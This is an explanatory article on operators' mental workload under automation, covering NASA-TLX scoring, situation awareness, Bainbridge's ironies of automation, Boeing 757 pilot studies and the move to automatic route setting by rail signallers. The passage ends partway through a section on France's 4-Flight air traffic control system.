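# Mental workload when work is automated: the first effect, the effect of learning, and the effect of clearer displays

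## Mental workload, automation and how their effects are measured

Mental workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies people at work with machines, developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, at first to find out how much mental work automated aircraft required of their pilots. A pilot who sits still and watches the instruments may be mentally idle or near the limit of their capacity, and an observer cannot easily tell which. The same problem has since arisen in power-station control rooms, in cars that steer while the driver watches the road, on ships' bridges, and in offices where software writes a draft and a person checks it.

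The people in all these jobs are operators, meaning that they use, supervise or back up an automated system. Automation researchers often expect a new system to raise operators' workload at first, weeks of practice to lower it again, and a clearer display of what the machine is doing to lower it further. There is evidence for and against each expectation. It needs careful interpretation because nobody can observe workload directly and the indirect measures of it often disagree.

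### Demand and capacity

Mental workload is the relation between the demands of a task and a person's limited capacity to meet them. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) traces how different versions of this idea developed (HCI is human–computer interaction). In 1973 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that attention is a single pool that people share out among their tasks, and that performance fails when the tasks together need more than the pool holds. Christopher Wickens's later multiple resource theory divides the pool, so that seeing draws on a different supply from hearing, spatial work from verbal work, and perceiving from acting. This is why a driver finds it easier to listen to directions than to read them, since reading competes with watching the road.

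The effect of automation on workload depends partly on whether people have one pool of mental resources or several. For example, a system might take over the steering and give the driver a status screen to watch. If there is one pool, workload falls as long as watching the screen takes less effort than steering did. If there are several, workload could rise even then, because the system frees the hands but adds work for the eyes, which were already busy.

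Researchers agree on little beyond this rough description. Babaei and colleagues cite a count of 68 definitions of mental workload in the literature. A useful one for comparing people before and after automation comes from Hart and Staveland's 1988 chapter, *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, which defines workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. Workload in this sense depends on the task's requirements, the circumstances, and the person's skills, behaviour and perceptions.

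The same task can load two people very differently. An experienced controller recognises a pattern that a trainee has to work out. A perfectionist spends more effort than a colleague who stops at "good enough". Hart and Staveland note that people who believe their workload is excessive may act as if overloaded, dropping tasks or hurrying, even when the objective demands are low. People also interpret "workload" differently when researchers ask them to rate it. Some think of time pressure, others of how hard they tried or how well the task went.

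Underload is a state in which a task demands so little that attention drifts and responses suffer. People in that state may still report that the task is hard. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, a survey of 550 studies, Hart points out that watching for rare events can look undemanding yet impose an extremely high workload because it is boring.

### Ratings, and how to compute a NASA-TLX score

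The most popular way to measure workload is to ask people to rate it. On NASA-TLX, Hart and Staveland's questionnaire, a person rates the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. Each scale is a line of 20 equal steps, and a mark on the line is converted to a number from 0 to 100. Five of the scales run from low to high, but performance runs from good to poor, so a high number there means that the person thinks they did badly. In its instructions for participants, NASA warns that this order has confused some people.

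In the full procedure, the person also compares all 15 possible pairs of the six scales and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the task's workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

Take an imaginary operator who has just spent an hour supervising an automated plant:

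| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time demand | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Total | 260 | 15 | 840 |

The weighted score is 840 / 15 = 56. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, a method called Raw TLX. This operator's raw score is 260 / 6, or about 43.

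Real ratings can also produce a gap of that size. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025), seven people filled in the full version after reading a chart. Their weighted average was 65.29, while the plain average of the same ratings was 51.81. Seven people are too few to show how large the gap usually is, but it makes sense that the weighted average was higher, since people tend to give the most weight to whatever they found hardest. It is unclear which version detects differences better. Hart found 29 studies that had compared them, with results in every direction, and concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". Because the two averages can differ this much, a weighted score from one experiment is not comparable with a raw score from another, even though both are called NASA-TLX.

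The total can also hide the effects of automation. If a system lowers someone's physical demand from 50 to 30 and raises their mental demand from 40 to 60, the raw score does not change. The separate scales are often more informative than the sum, and a study that reports only the sum may miss the change it was designed to detect.

Babaei and colleagues describe evidence that workload ratings follow an S-shaped curve as the real load rises. Equal steps on the scale therefore do not mean equal steps in load, and a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. Even people whose only task was to wait have produced average scores of 12 and 14.8. Hart sees no agreed "redline" above which workload becomes too high.

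Workload ratings can also be unreliable because people usually give them afterwards, from memory, and Hart and Staveland stress that each moment's experience displaces the last. People also judge a task against whatever they did just before it, so a driver who rates an automated trip straight after a tiring manual one is partly rating the difference between the two. Failure can itself make a task feel more demanding, so when poor performance and high ratings occur together, it is hard to tell which caused the other.

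### Side tasks and bodily signals

A second approach tries to measure the capacity a task leaves unused. In a detection response task, the person does the main job and also presses a button at each buzz, light or tone, typically every few seconds. If the main job takes up more capacity, less remains for the button, and responses come later or not at all. The researcher records response times and misses. Unlike ratings, these measurements do not depend on what anyone understands by "workload", and they continue throughout the task, so they can show difficulty that lasts only half a minute.

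The reasoning depends on people putting the main job first. Someone who concentrates on pressing the button quickly and neglects the driving will seem to have spare capacity. The side task also adds work, and in a very quiet job it may even help to keep the person awake. If Wickens is right about separate mental resources, a buzz on the shoulder may compete only weakly with a mostly visual job and so understate the visual workload. Underload creates the worst ambiguity for research on automation, because a drowsy operator with nothing to do misses signals, as an overloaded one does. Researchers conventionally interpret slow responses as a sign of high workload, but in a highly automated system they can be a sign of very low workload.

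Researchers can measure workload from bodily signals without asking people for their opinion or giving them an extra task. Heart rate tends to rise with mental effort, the beats become more regular, and the pupils widen. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, shows changes in rhythm as people concentrate. But all of these signals also change for reasons other than workload. Fear, coffee and climbing stairs raise heart rate, pupils respond far more strongly to light than to thought, and jaw or eye movements disturb an EEG. Automation can make heart rate harder to interpret, because a driver who stops turning the wheel moves less, and the heart may slow for that reason alone.

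### Why the measures disagree

Measures of mental workload mostly do not rise and fall together, although good measures should if workload is one quantity. In *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) found that individual measures respond when a task becomes harder but correspond poorly with one another, and they advised particular caution about using them to judge a single operator. In *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial*, Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues (2014) applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of measures that vary together. Each group belonged to one bodily system, and they found no general workload factor across the groups.

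Part of the explanation is that the measures cover different periods of time. Babaei and colleagues describe Xie and Salvendy's distinction between workload at each instant, its peak, its average, and its total over the task. A side task can track workload from moment to moment, while a questionnaire at the end combines the peak, average and total in unknown proportions.

People also adjust when a job gets harder. They can put in more effort to keep their performance steady, so their workload rating rises but their error count doesn't. Or they can lower their standards, in which case they make more errors but their rating stays flat.

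"Mental workload" may be a convenient label for several different things. Matthews et al. have suggested that ratings may describe how operators perceive themselves and be only loosely connected to what the brain is doing. Ratings would still be useful, because how burdened people feel affects whether they switch a system on and whether they stay in the job. But a rating could fall while response times stay the same without either measure being wrong, so a claim that automation "reduced workload" is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

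### Situation awareness

An operator can be comfortable and still have lost track of what is going on, so many studies of automation also measure situation awareness. The standard account is by the engineer Mica Endsley. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) sets out its three levels, each of which builds on the one below it. The first is perception, as when a military pilot sees three enemy aircraft and notes where they are. The second is comprehension, when the pilot understands what the aircraft's position and spacing imply about their aims. The third is projection, when the pilot anticipates whether they will attack.

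One of the two common ways to measure situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher pauses a simulation without warning, usually blanking the screens, and asks the operator factual questions, such as how high the nearest aircraft is, which pump is running or what will happen next. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's records. This tests knowledge directly, but it requires a task that can be paused. It also partly tests memory, so an operator who knows exactly where to look something up gets no credit for that.

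SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, asks people to rate themselves. In its usual form the score is understanding minus the difference between the demand on a person's attention and the supply of it:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

SART is quick to use and works in a real vehicle. But people don't know what they have missed, so they may rate their awareness highly even when it is poor. The formula also includes workload, so if a new display lowers felt demand by three points without teaching the operator anything, the SART score still rises by three. A study that reports lower workload and better awareness from NASA-TLX and SART may therefore have counted one improvement twice.

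Hart found that the correlation between workload and awareness in the literature was sometimes positive, sometimes negative and sometimes absent. An operator with a high workload may know a great deal about what is happening because they are working hard to keep up, or very little because they are overloaded.

### Degree of automation and Bainbridge's argument

The degree of automation is how much of the work a machine does, from gathering information to acting on it. At the lowest degree, a person does everything. At successively higher degrees, a system might highlight two aircraft on converging paths, recommend a turn, or carry out the turn unless the operator objects. At the highest degree, it decides and acts alone. Bhaskara relays the observations that a higher degree of automation may leave less work for the person but also requires more monitoring from them.

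*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why the second could undo the first. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mostly about industrial process plants. Designers of these plants automated whatever they could and left operators the rest, which she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In practice, operators watched the automatic system and took over when it failed.

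People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An alarm can replace constant monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the owners installed a computer because it can process more factors than a person can, and faster, then no person can check its decisions as it makes them.

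Taking over from automation is more demanding than monitoring it. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months monitoring may have become a beginner again, and a beginner's clumsy corrections need further corrections, which add to the workload. The operator also lacks knowledge of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator called in suddenly by an alarm has no time to do this. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter load than average. Bainbridge concluded that automation can make the difficult parts of a task harder by taking away the easy parts.

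Bainbridge reasoned mostly from plant experience and older laboratory work and offered few measurements of workload under automation. One came from a 1980 study by Ephrath, in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

If the argument is right, workload should stay low for long stretches and occasionally rise steeply. Later studies can test this prediction, which is more about how workload changes over time than about its level. An experiment in which the automation works perfectly for an hour will record only a low stretch and may accurately show that workload fell.

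### What practice changes

Changing gear with a clutch takes a new driver's full attention, but a year later the same driver can do it while holding a conversation. Psychologists describe this as a move from controlled processing, which is slow and needs attention at every step, to automatic processing, which is fast and needs very little. Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin showed in 1977 that automatic processing develops when the same signal consistently requires the same response, and hardly develops when the right response keeps changing. An automated system that behaves predictably should therefore become less tiring to use with practice, while one that reacts differently in situations that look alike may stay tiring for a long time.

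The speed of a practised task often follows a power law:

T = aN^(−b)

Here T is the time the task takes on the Nth attempt, a is the time on the first attempt, and b sets how fast the person learns. With b = 0.3, each doubling of practice multiplies the time by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, a cut of about 19%. A task that takes 100 seconds at first takes 81 on the second attempt, 66 on the fourth and 54 on the eighth. The hundredth attempt takes about 25 seconds and the two-hundredth about 20, so a hundred further repetitions save less than five seconds. Halving the time from any starting point takes about ten times as many attempts in total. Such curves fit averages over many people fairly well, but some psychologists have found that an exponential curve fits single learners better.

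The formula describes only time, so it does not forecast workload. Suppose the person in the example concentrates just as hard at the eighth attempt as at the first. The total effort per task has fallen by almost half, because the task is shorter, but the average intensity has not changed. A questionnaire might reflect either total effort or intensity. Babaei and colleagues mention a definition by Wickens under which the two laws would coincide, where workload is the time a task requires divided by the time available. With two minutes available, going from 100 seconds to 81 lowers the ratio from 0.83 to 0.68. But employers may respond to faster work by sending more of it. If the time available shrinks to 97 seconds, the ratio returns to 0.83.

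N also poses a problem for automation because it counts attempts at only one particular task. A driver may switch a steering system on and off several hundred times in a few months and become very fluent at it, yet never have to take over after a serious failure in that time. Practice could well make ordinary use easier while leaving the rare interventions Bainbridge described as hard as they were on the first day, or harder, as manual skill fades.

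### Transparency

Transparency means showing the operator what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. It is an obvious remedy if part of the difficulty is that operators cannot tell what the machine is doing. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, set out the most widely used scheme. It adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to situations that include an automated agent.

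At level 1 the display shows the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds the agent's reasons, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds the outcome the agent predicts, with the chance of success or failure and the uncertainty in that prediction. For example, a plant controller might show at level 1 that it is about to open valve 4 to lower the pressure in a tank. At level 2 it would add that the pressure is rising faster than the usual outlet can relieve it and that valve 3 is out for repair. At level 3 it would add that it expects normal pressure in six minutes, give or take two, with a one-in-ten chance that the operator will have to shut down the feed.

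The levels differ from Endsley's in that a display can leave out the middle one, whereas a person must perceive and understand a situation before projecting how it will develop. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

It is an open question whether this should raise or lower workload, and Chen and colleagues gave reasons to expect either. More information gives the operator more to read and process, so workload should rise. But a system that calculates the likely outcome spares the operator from calculating it, which should offset at least part of the increase. They also pointed to designs that might reduce the effort of reading, such as graphics that combine several facts in one shape, using a thicker line or a fainter icon in place of a sentence.

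Whether a fuller display lowers or raises workload probably depends on what the operator was doing before the display changed. It can save a lot of work for operators who were already checking every recommendation by hand, like those in Ephrath's study. Operators who were accepting the recommendations without checking them have no such work to save, so a fuller display can only add to their workload, however much it improves their understanding of the situation.

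## Airline pilots and the computerised cockpit of the Boeing 757

The Boeing 757 entered airline service in 1983, the year Bainbridge argued that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder. Its flight management computer could guide the aircraft from shortly after take-off until it was rolling along the runway after landing. Colour screens replaced many of the dials, so pilots called the flight deck a "glass cockpit". The 757 was flown by two pilots, whereas many older airliners also carried a flight engineer. *Workload in the Glass Cockpit* (Roscoe, 1992) describes the worry at the time that two people might not cope when the work was heaviest.

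Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, followed 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), he reported that the pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight.

Wiener gave the pilots a list of 36 statements to agree or disagree with. One was "Automation does not reduce total workload, because there is more to monitor now." About half of them agreed, according to Roscoe, although more than 90% thought the new displays were a big step forward. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, put the same statement to other pilots a decade later, and describe Wiener's pilots as split into two almost equal camps. Wiener's pilots were experienced with the aircraft,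 and by the second round of questionnaires the median pilot had flown the 757 for 1,100 hours.

Pilots would agree with that statement whether they found the 757 as demanding as the old aircraft or more demanding, so the result does not show how many felt that their workload had risen. In a separate summary in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener wrote only that workload "may be increased or decreased". The new cockpits required less physical work, but more planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives.

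### What the flight management computer took over, and the work it created

On an older airliner such as the DC-9, pilots navigated by tuning in a radio beacon, dialling a course and following a needle. They worked out for themselves when to start descending. A common rule is to allow three nautical miles for every thousand feet of descent, so an aircraft descending from 35,000 feet to 5,000 starts about 90 miles out. The 757's computer stores the route as a list of points, with any height and speed limits at each, and calculates how fast to fly and where to start descending. It sends commands to the autopilot and the automatic throttles, and draws the route on a moving map.

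The pilots first have to type the route into the computer. In the 1990s, Wiener, Chute and Moses studied Continental Airlines pilots who were moving to the 757, and collected written comments as well as ratings. The Flight Safety Foundation's 1999 edition of their report, *Transition to Glass*, reproduces many of the comments. One pilot wrote that loading the computer properly took 10 to 15 minutes, "with numerous opportunities for errors".

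Pilots also have to check what they have typed, because the aircraft will accurately follow a wrong route if they enter one. Some check the computer's calculations too. A Continental pilot who used to fly the DC-9 still worked out each descent by hand, compared the answer with the computer's, and then watched the speed, the throttles and the map to make sure the aircraft was doing what it should. On such descents, the pilot wrote, "it's easier to fly the plane than the 'computer.'" Like the operators in Ephrath's experiment, this pilot was both doing the old job and supervising the machine.

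The autopilot has many modes, each a different rule for controlling the aircraft. One mode follows the calculated path down and lets the speed vary, while another holds the speed and lets the aircraft drift off the path. The autopilot sometimes changes mode without a command from the pilots, and only a short label on the instrument panel marks the change. A pilot who misses the label may expect one thing while the aircraft does another, a problem known as mode confusion. Hutchins and colleagues note that the full logic of the modes fills dozens of pages of diagrams and is probably too complex for even the engineers who created it to understand easily. According to the journalist David Learmount, an international review led by the US Federal Aviation Administration in the 1990s concluded that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what the automation could do and how it behaved.

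### A late change of runway

Suppose a 757 is 20 miles from landing and flying at 240 knots, or four nautical miles a minute. The crew programmed an approach to the left-hand runway an hour ago, and now the controller gives them the right-hand one. In a DC-9 they would tune a new frequency, dial a new course, look at the chart and turn. In the 757, if they want to keep using the computer, one of them looks down at the keypad and has to:

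1. find the new runway in the computer's list and select its approach;
2. join that approach to the route the aircraft is already following, since there is often a gap between the two;
3. put back any height or speed limits that the change has erased;
4. compare the new route on the map with the chart, and get the other pilot's agreement before activating it;
5. check which modes the autopilot is now in.

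If this takes 90 seconds, the aircraft has covered six of its 20 miles. Meanwhile the other pilot is flying and slowing the aircraft, looking for traffic and perhaps answering the radio, so nobody is free to notice a mistake.

The crew can avoid most of these steps by switching the autopilot to a simpler mode and dialling in headings and heights themselves. A Continental pilot who sometimes felt "overwhelmed" by late changes did this, and updated the computer when there was time. This is sensible, but it means doing without the computer's help in the busiest part of the flight. Another pilot missed the old instruments because "you tuned it, dialed it and flew it", and both pilots in the cockpit knew what was going on.

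Crews get into trouble when both pilots look down at the same time. Wiener and colleagues quote an incident report from a crew, not necessarily in a 757, who were descending towards Cleveland and had to cross a point at 24,000 feet. One pilot set 10,000 by mistake. Both then concentrated on programming the descent, and when the controller asked for their altitude, they had already descended through 22,000. No other aircraft was in the way.

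In 1995, an American Airlines 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after its crew accepted a late change of runway. Gil, Kaber and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Modes of Cockpit Automation on Pilot Performance and Workload*, cite an analysis of the crash by Endsley and Strauch. The pilots did not know that deleting points from their route had disabled the computer's control of the vertical path.

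Wiener called this kind of equipment "clumsy automation", meaning that it reduces work when work is light and adds to it when work is heavy. The computer leaves pilots with less to do in cruise, when they already have little to do, but gives them typing to do near the airport. Average workload over a flight could therefore fall while the peak rises, and a pilot asked about "total workload" has to weigh three easy hours against ten hard minutes. This may be partly why Wiener's pilots were evenly divided on the question.

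### Complaints that faded and complaints that lasted

Wiener and colleagues gave the Continental pilots questionnaires on the first day of training, about four months later, and after about a year on the aircraft. Of the 147 pilots in the first round, 102 answered the second and 99 the third. In the second and third rounds they compared the 757's workload with that of their previous aircraft in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers:

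| Workload in the 757 | After about four months | After about a year |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 6 | 10 |
| Less | 15 | 17 |
| About the same | 13 | 13 |
| More | 8 | 4 |
| Much more | 3 | 4 |
| Shifted or different | 0 | 3 |
| Total answers | 45 | 51 |

The share of pilots who found the workload lower rose from 47% to 53%, and the share who found it higher fell from 24% to 16%. These changes fit the idea that practice helps, but with so few answers they could easily be due to chance.

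The agree-or-disagree statements are better evidence of change, because the researchers matched each pilot's answers over time. In the first few months, pilots became less inclined to agree that workload near airports was too high. Between then and the end of the year, they became less inclined to agree that the 757 had modes and features they did not understand. By the end, 91 of 94 said they felt comfortable in the aircraft. Worry about having too little time to look outside also fell at first. The report's table shows this worry then growing again, but its text contradicts the table by describing a change in the aircraft's favour.

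These results are probably biased in favour of the 757, because many of the pilots who moved to other aircraft stopped answering, and they may have been the ones who liked it least.

Hutchins and colleagues surveyed a much more experienced group in 1998. Their 562 pilots averaged 2,657 hours on the 757 and its near-twin, the 767, and had finished training for it an average of five years earlier. Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were less likely to say that modes confused them, that the automation surprised them, or that it failed to reduce their workload. Total flying hours had no such benefit, and pilots with long careers were more likely to say that automation did not reduce workload. Practice with the computer therefore seems to help, rather than general skill as a pilot.

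The pilots still had some complaints after all that practice. Their average agreement that the automation did surprising things was still 3.37, on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement. They were sharply divided on whether setting up and managing the automation took longer than flying by hand or with a plain autopilot, but they leaned towards saying that it did, whereas Wiener's pilots had leaned the other way. Hutchins and colleagues suggest that busier skies may have forced crews to reprogram more often in flight, or that the two airlines had different policies. *Flying Glass* (Mitchell, Vermeulen and Naidoo, 2009) describes a 1991 survey of 1,372 British pilots in which those with more hours on their aircraft thought less of its design, because they had found its faults through daily use.

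The pattern makes sense if some of the load comes from inexperience and some from the design. New pilots have to search for the right page on the screen, but after a few months of flying they mostly know where to look. Experts go straight to the page but still have to press the keys, wait for the computer and check the result. Practice doesn't shorten the wait, and after a year on the aircraft two Continental pilots were asking for a faster computer.

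Two other sources of workload had little to do with the computer. Several pilots who came from aircraft with three-person crews blamed the extra work on losing their flight engineer, and one thought the aircraft should never have gone into service with a crew of two. Many also complained that air traffic controllers changed their instructions late or did not understand what the automation could do.

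### Opinion surveys compared with measurements

All of this is opinion. Neither Wiener, in the 757 study, nor Hutchins and colleagues measured workload under controlled conditions, with crews flying the same arrival in an old aircraft and a new one.

*Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, a follow-up to the Hutchins survey, gives a further reason for caution. It describes interviews with pilots who were about to train on a highly automated Airbus and had not yet flown it. From these pilots' beliefs, the researchers predicted whether answers to ten of the survey's statements would cluster together or split into separate groups, and they were right about nine, including the one on workload. This is less impressive because they already had the survey results. But if pilots who have never flown the aircraft hold much the same views as those who have, some of the answers in such surveys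 must come from what pilots tell one another.

The most reassuring survey has the same problem. In 2008, 172 pilots at a large South African airline wrote comments on their glass cockpits, which Mitchell and colleagues sorted by theme. They found 96 references to the glass cockpit, none of them negative, and 67 to situation awareness, most of them full of praise. Workload came up only 17 times, though some pilots warned that it could become extreme if crews relied too heavily on the computers. After 20 years of such cockpits, workload was evidently not pilots' main concern, but the number of times people mention a problem is a poor measure of how hard they are working.

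Roscoe, a former chief medical officer of the British airline Britannia Airways, thought Wiener's statement about workload was leading and collected measurements instead. Twelve Britannia pilots rated their workload on a ten-point scale during ordinary passenger flights, first in the older Boeing 737 and later in the 767, while Roscoe's team recorded their heart rates. Over 73 flights, workload was almost always noticeably lower in the 767. Most of the data came from take-offs, climbs, approaches and landings, when clumsy automation should do the most harm. Pilots gave automatic landings an average rating under 2.5, compared with about 3.5 for approaches and landings flown by hand.

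Of 37 Britannia pilots whom Roscoe interviewed, 32 also said that the 767 had often felt more demanding than the 737 when they first converted to it, especially just before and during departure. After about six months it rarely did. Roscoe acknowledged that memory could have exaggerated the improvement. The first officers who went back to the 737 when they became captains provide more persuasive evidence. They found it much harder work, and although it became easier with time, it stayed harder than the 767. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, the difference should have disappeared.

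Roscoe's figures are the best evidence here that the new cockpit reduced workload on normal flights. But they come from a small group at one airline, and Roscoe did not separate arrivals with a late change from those that went to plan, so the figures cannot rule out the peaks in workload that Wiener's pilots described.

The two pilots also do not share the benefit equally. One pilot flies while the other monitors, talks to controllers and makes many of the settings. On departures in the 767, the flying pilot had less to do than in the 737, but the monitoring pilot had more, because the system needed frequent adjustments. Five first officers rated monitoring slightly harder than flying on departure (3.36 against 3.20) and flying slightly harder on arrival (3.44 against 3.22).

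A recent experiment found a clearer difference in workload on arrival. In *From Flying to Monitoring in the Future Flight Deck*, Gao, Xian and colleagues (2024) had 57 Boeing 737 pilots make three simulator approaches in poor visibility. The pilots' average workload, on a shortened NASA-TLX running from 1 to 5, was 3.54 when flying, 2.93 when monitoring an instructor who flew, and 2.87 when monitoring the autopilot alone. Everyone flew first and monitored afterwards, so some of the drop may be due to practice. Each approach began only six miles from the runway, which gave about two and a half minutes of monitoring, too little for boredom to set in. The pilots also had no runway change to deal with.

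Simulator studies in which crews had to replan come closer to testing Wiener's idea. In one, Gil and colleagues had airline pilots fly into Reno with a storm across their route. In the least automated version, pilots picked the points of a new route, calculated the fuel and typed everything in. In the most automated, the computer chose and loaded a route, and the pilot checked it and pressed a key. Workload broadly fell as automation increased, as the researchers had predicted. The comparison was uneven, because pilots had 60 or 80 miles to finish with the least automated version and only 10 or 13 with the most automated. Still, the result suggests that much of the clumsiness is in the typing and calculating, and that designers can remove it.

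*The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* (Wiener and others, 1991) reports a less favourable result from a simulator experiment in which crews flew the same mission in either the traditional DC-9 or its computerised successor, the MD-88. The DC-9 crews rated their workload lower than the MD-88 crews rated theirs. Performance differed little, but the MD-88 crews did not do better on any measure.

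Even when automation does lower workload, pilots may not fly better. Gil and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Kaber in which pilots received a change of runway during an approach. Pilots who had been using the flight management computer had a lower workload than those using simpler automation, on both ratings and objective measures, but they were more likely to forget critical procedures and to make errors in controlling the flight path. Wiener's term implies that a late change should feel harder in an automated cockpit. These pilots did not find the change harder, even though they handled it worse, so a survey about workload would have missed the problem.

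## Rail signallers and air traffic controllers moving to new control systems

Rail signallers decide which train goes through a junction first and set its route by switching the points and signals ahead of it. On much of the British network, software called automatic route setting can now do this. It compares each train's position with the timetable, works out which train should go first where two conflict, and sets the routes.

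In *Impact of Automation* (2015), Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested how much work this saves. Six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there, ran the same half-hour of timetable three times on a training simulator that works like their real desk. They set every route by hand in one run, used auto-routes in another, and used automatic route setting in a third. Auto-routes are a simpler aid that sends every train along the same fixed path until the signaller cancels it. The order of the runs varied between signallers. Halfway through each run, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to send trains around it.

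The signallers rated their workload aloud every two minutes, so the ratings depended less on memory than NASA-TLX scores usually do. They used a nine-point scale designed for their job. The simulator also scored each run by how well the trains kept to the timetable.

| Method | Workload before the closure | Workload after it | Rise | Score for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4.40 | 5.52 | 1.12 | 75% |
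| Auto-routes | 3.31 | 4.37 | 1.06 | 82% |
| Automatic route setting | 1.77 | 3.69 | 1.92 | 85% |

Workload fell with each increase in automation, both before and after the closure. The ratings seem to reflect thinking as well as hand movements, because signallers working by hand used the trackerball no more after the closure than before, but rated their workload higher.

The closure raised workload most under automatic route setting. Signallers who had mostly been watching suddenly had to route trains themselves, whereas in the other two runs they were already doing some or all of the routing. Bainbridge's argument implies this steep rise. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the system could be called "clumsy", Wiener's word for automation that helps least when work is heaviest. That seems a little harsh, since even after the closure the signallers found automatic route setting easier than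 working by hand.

The case for automatic route setting over the simpler auto-routes is weaker. Its workload advantage shrank from about 1.5 points to 0.7 once the platform closed. The difference in timetable scores was small enough to be chance, and two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes. Balfe and colleagues conclude that intermediate automation may bring much of the benefit at lower cost and with less complexity.

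The sample was very small, and the researchers struggled to recruit even six people because the signal box was short of staff. They also kept communication to a minimum so that it would not affect the comparison. Real disruption involves a great deal of communication, and delays can spread for hours, so the ratings after the closure probably understate the workload on a bad day. If these signallers normally relied on automatic route setting, they may also have been out of practice at working by hand, which would exaggerate how much automation reduced their workload.

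### Guessing what the software will do next

An earlier study by the same group, based on signallers' accounts rather than ratings, was less favourable to automation. As Balfe and colleagues summarise it, physical work had fallen but mental work may have risen, because signallers had to anticipate what the software would do to control it. During disruption, the software did not reduce workload.

Suppose a late express and a punctual stopping train are approaching the same junction. A signaller working by hand chooses which goes first and sets its route. With automatic route setting, the signaller has to work out which train the software will send first, when it will set the route, and whether its rules cover the day's problem. The rules may not cover it, because the designers could not foresee every circumstance and the timetable may have changed since. A signaller who disagrees with the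 likely choice has to act before the software sets the route.

Signallers usually do this with a workaround. They can place an electronic "reminder" on a signal to stop anyone setting a route past it, for example when the track beyond is closed. They also use reminders to hold back the software when there is no safety problem and they just want a different train to go first. In the experiment, signallers spent an average of 14 seconds of each quarter-hour on reminders with automatic route setting, and two or three seconds with the other methods, although the closed platform needed protecting with all three methods.

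A display of the software's next few decisions would remove much of the guesswork, but Balfe and colleagues did not test one, and their paper makes no recommendation about feedback. They acknowledge that their scheme for grading automation leaves out feedback and how easily people can understand a system. They say that either could have influenced the results and that researchers should investigate this. Two systems that do the same share of the work might therefore produce quite different workloads. Researchers have tested this possibility more directly in nuclear control rooms.

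### When the work becomes too easy

The signallers spent about six minutes of each quarter-hour leaning back and watching the screens with automatic route setting, compared with about 20 seconds when working by hand. Balfe and colleagues interpret this as a sensible way for signallers to save effort while keeping some awareness of the trains. It could also be the beginning of underload.

Mark Young, an inspector at the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, is mainly worried about the second possibility in *Automation and mental workload* (2022), a paper he wrote for the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). He argues that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task requires too little of them, so a sudden problem can overwhelm an operator who would have coped with it on a busier day.

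Young gives two examples from the London Underground in 2018. Both involved trains that drive themselves between stations, while an operator in the cab handles the doors and starts the train. At Notting Hill Gate, the operator set off without noticing a passenger trapped in the doors, and the train dragged her along the platform and about 15 metres into the tunnel, seriously injuring her. At Finchley Road, an operator dealing with a door fault bypassed the safety interlock, unaware that doors were open. The train ran for 56 seconds with ten doorways open and reached 62 km/h. Investigators thought underload had probably contributed to both incidents.

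They inferred this afterwards from how repetitive the job was, and nobody had measured either operator's workload. The signalling experiment cannot settle the matter either, because 15 quiet minutes is a short time for attention to drift, and its timetable scores do not separate the minutes before the closure from those after it. But if Young is right, the lowest rating in the table, 1.77, is not necessarily the best. Young suggests breaking up automated work with spells of manual control, which would deliberately restore some of the workload that the automation had removed.

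### France's changeover to 4-Flight

The six signallers already knew the software well, so their ratings reflect its effect after users have learned it. The effect may be very different in the first weeks with a new system. France's air traffic controllers have been moving to a new system one centre at a time since 2022.

The air traffic controllers' new system, 4-Flight, replaces one whose basic design dates from the 1970s. It continually updates the predicted path of each flight, shows on screen the information controllers used to keep on paper strips, and warns of conflicts between aircraft up to five minutes ahead. Controllers still decide what to tell each pilot, whereas automatic route setting makes most routine decisions for signallers.

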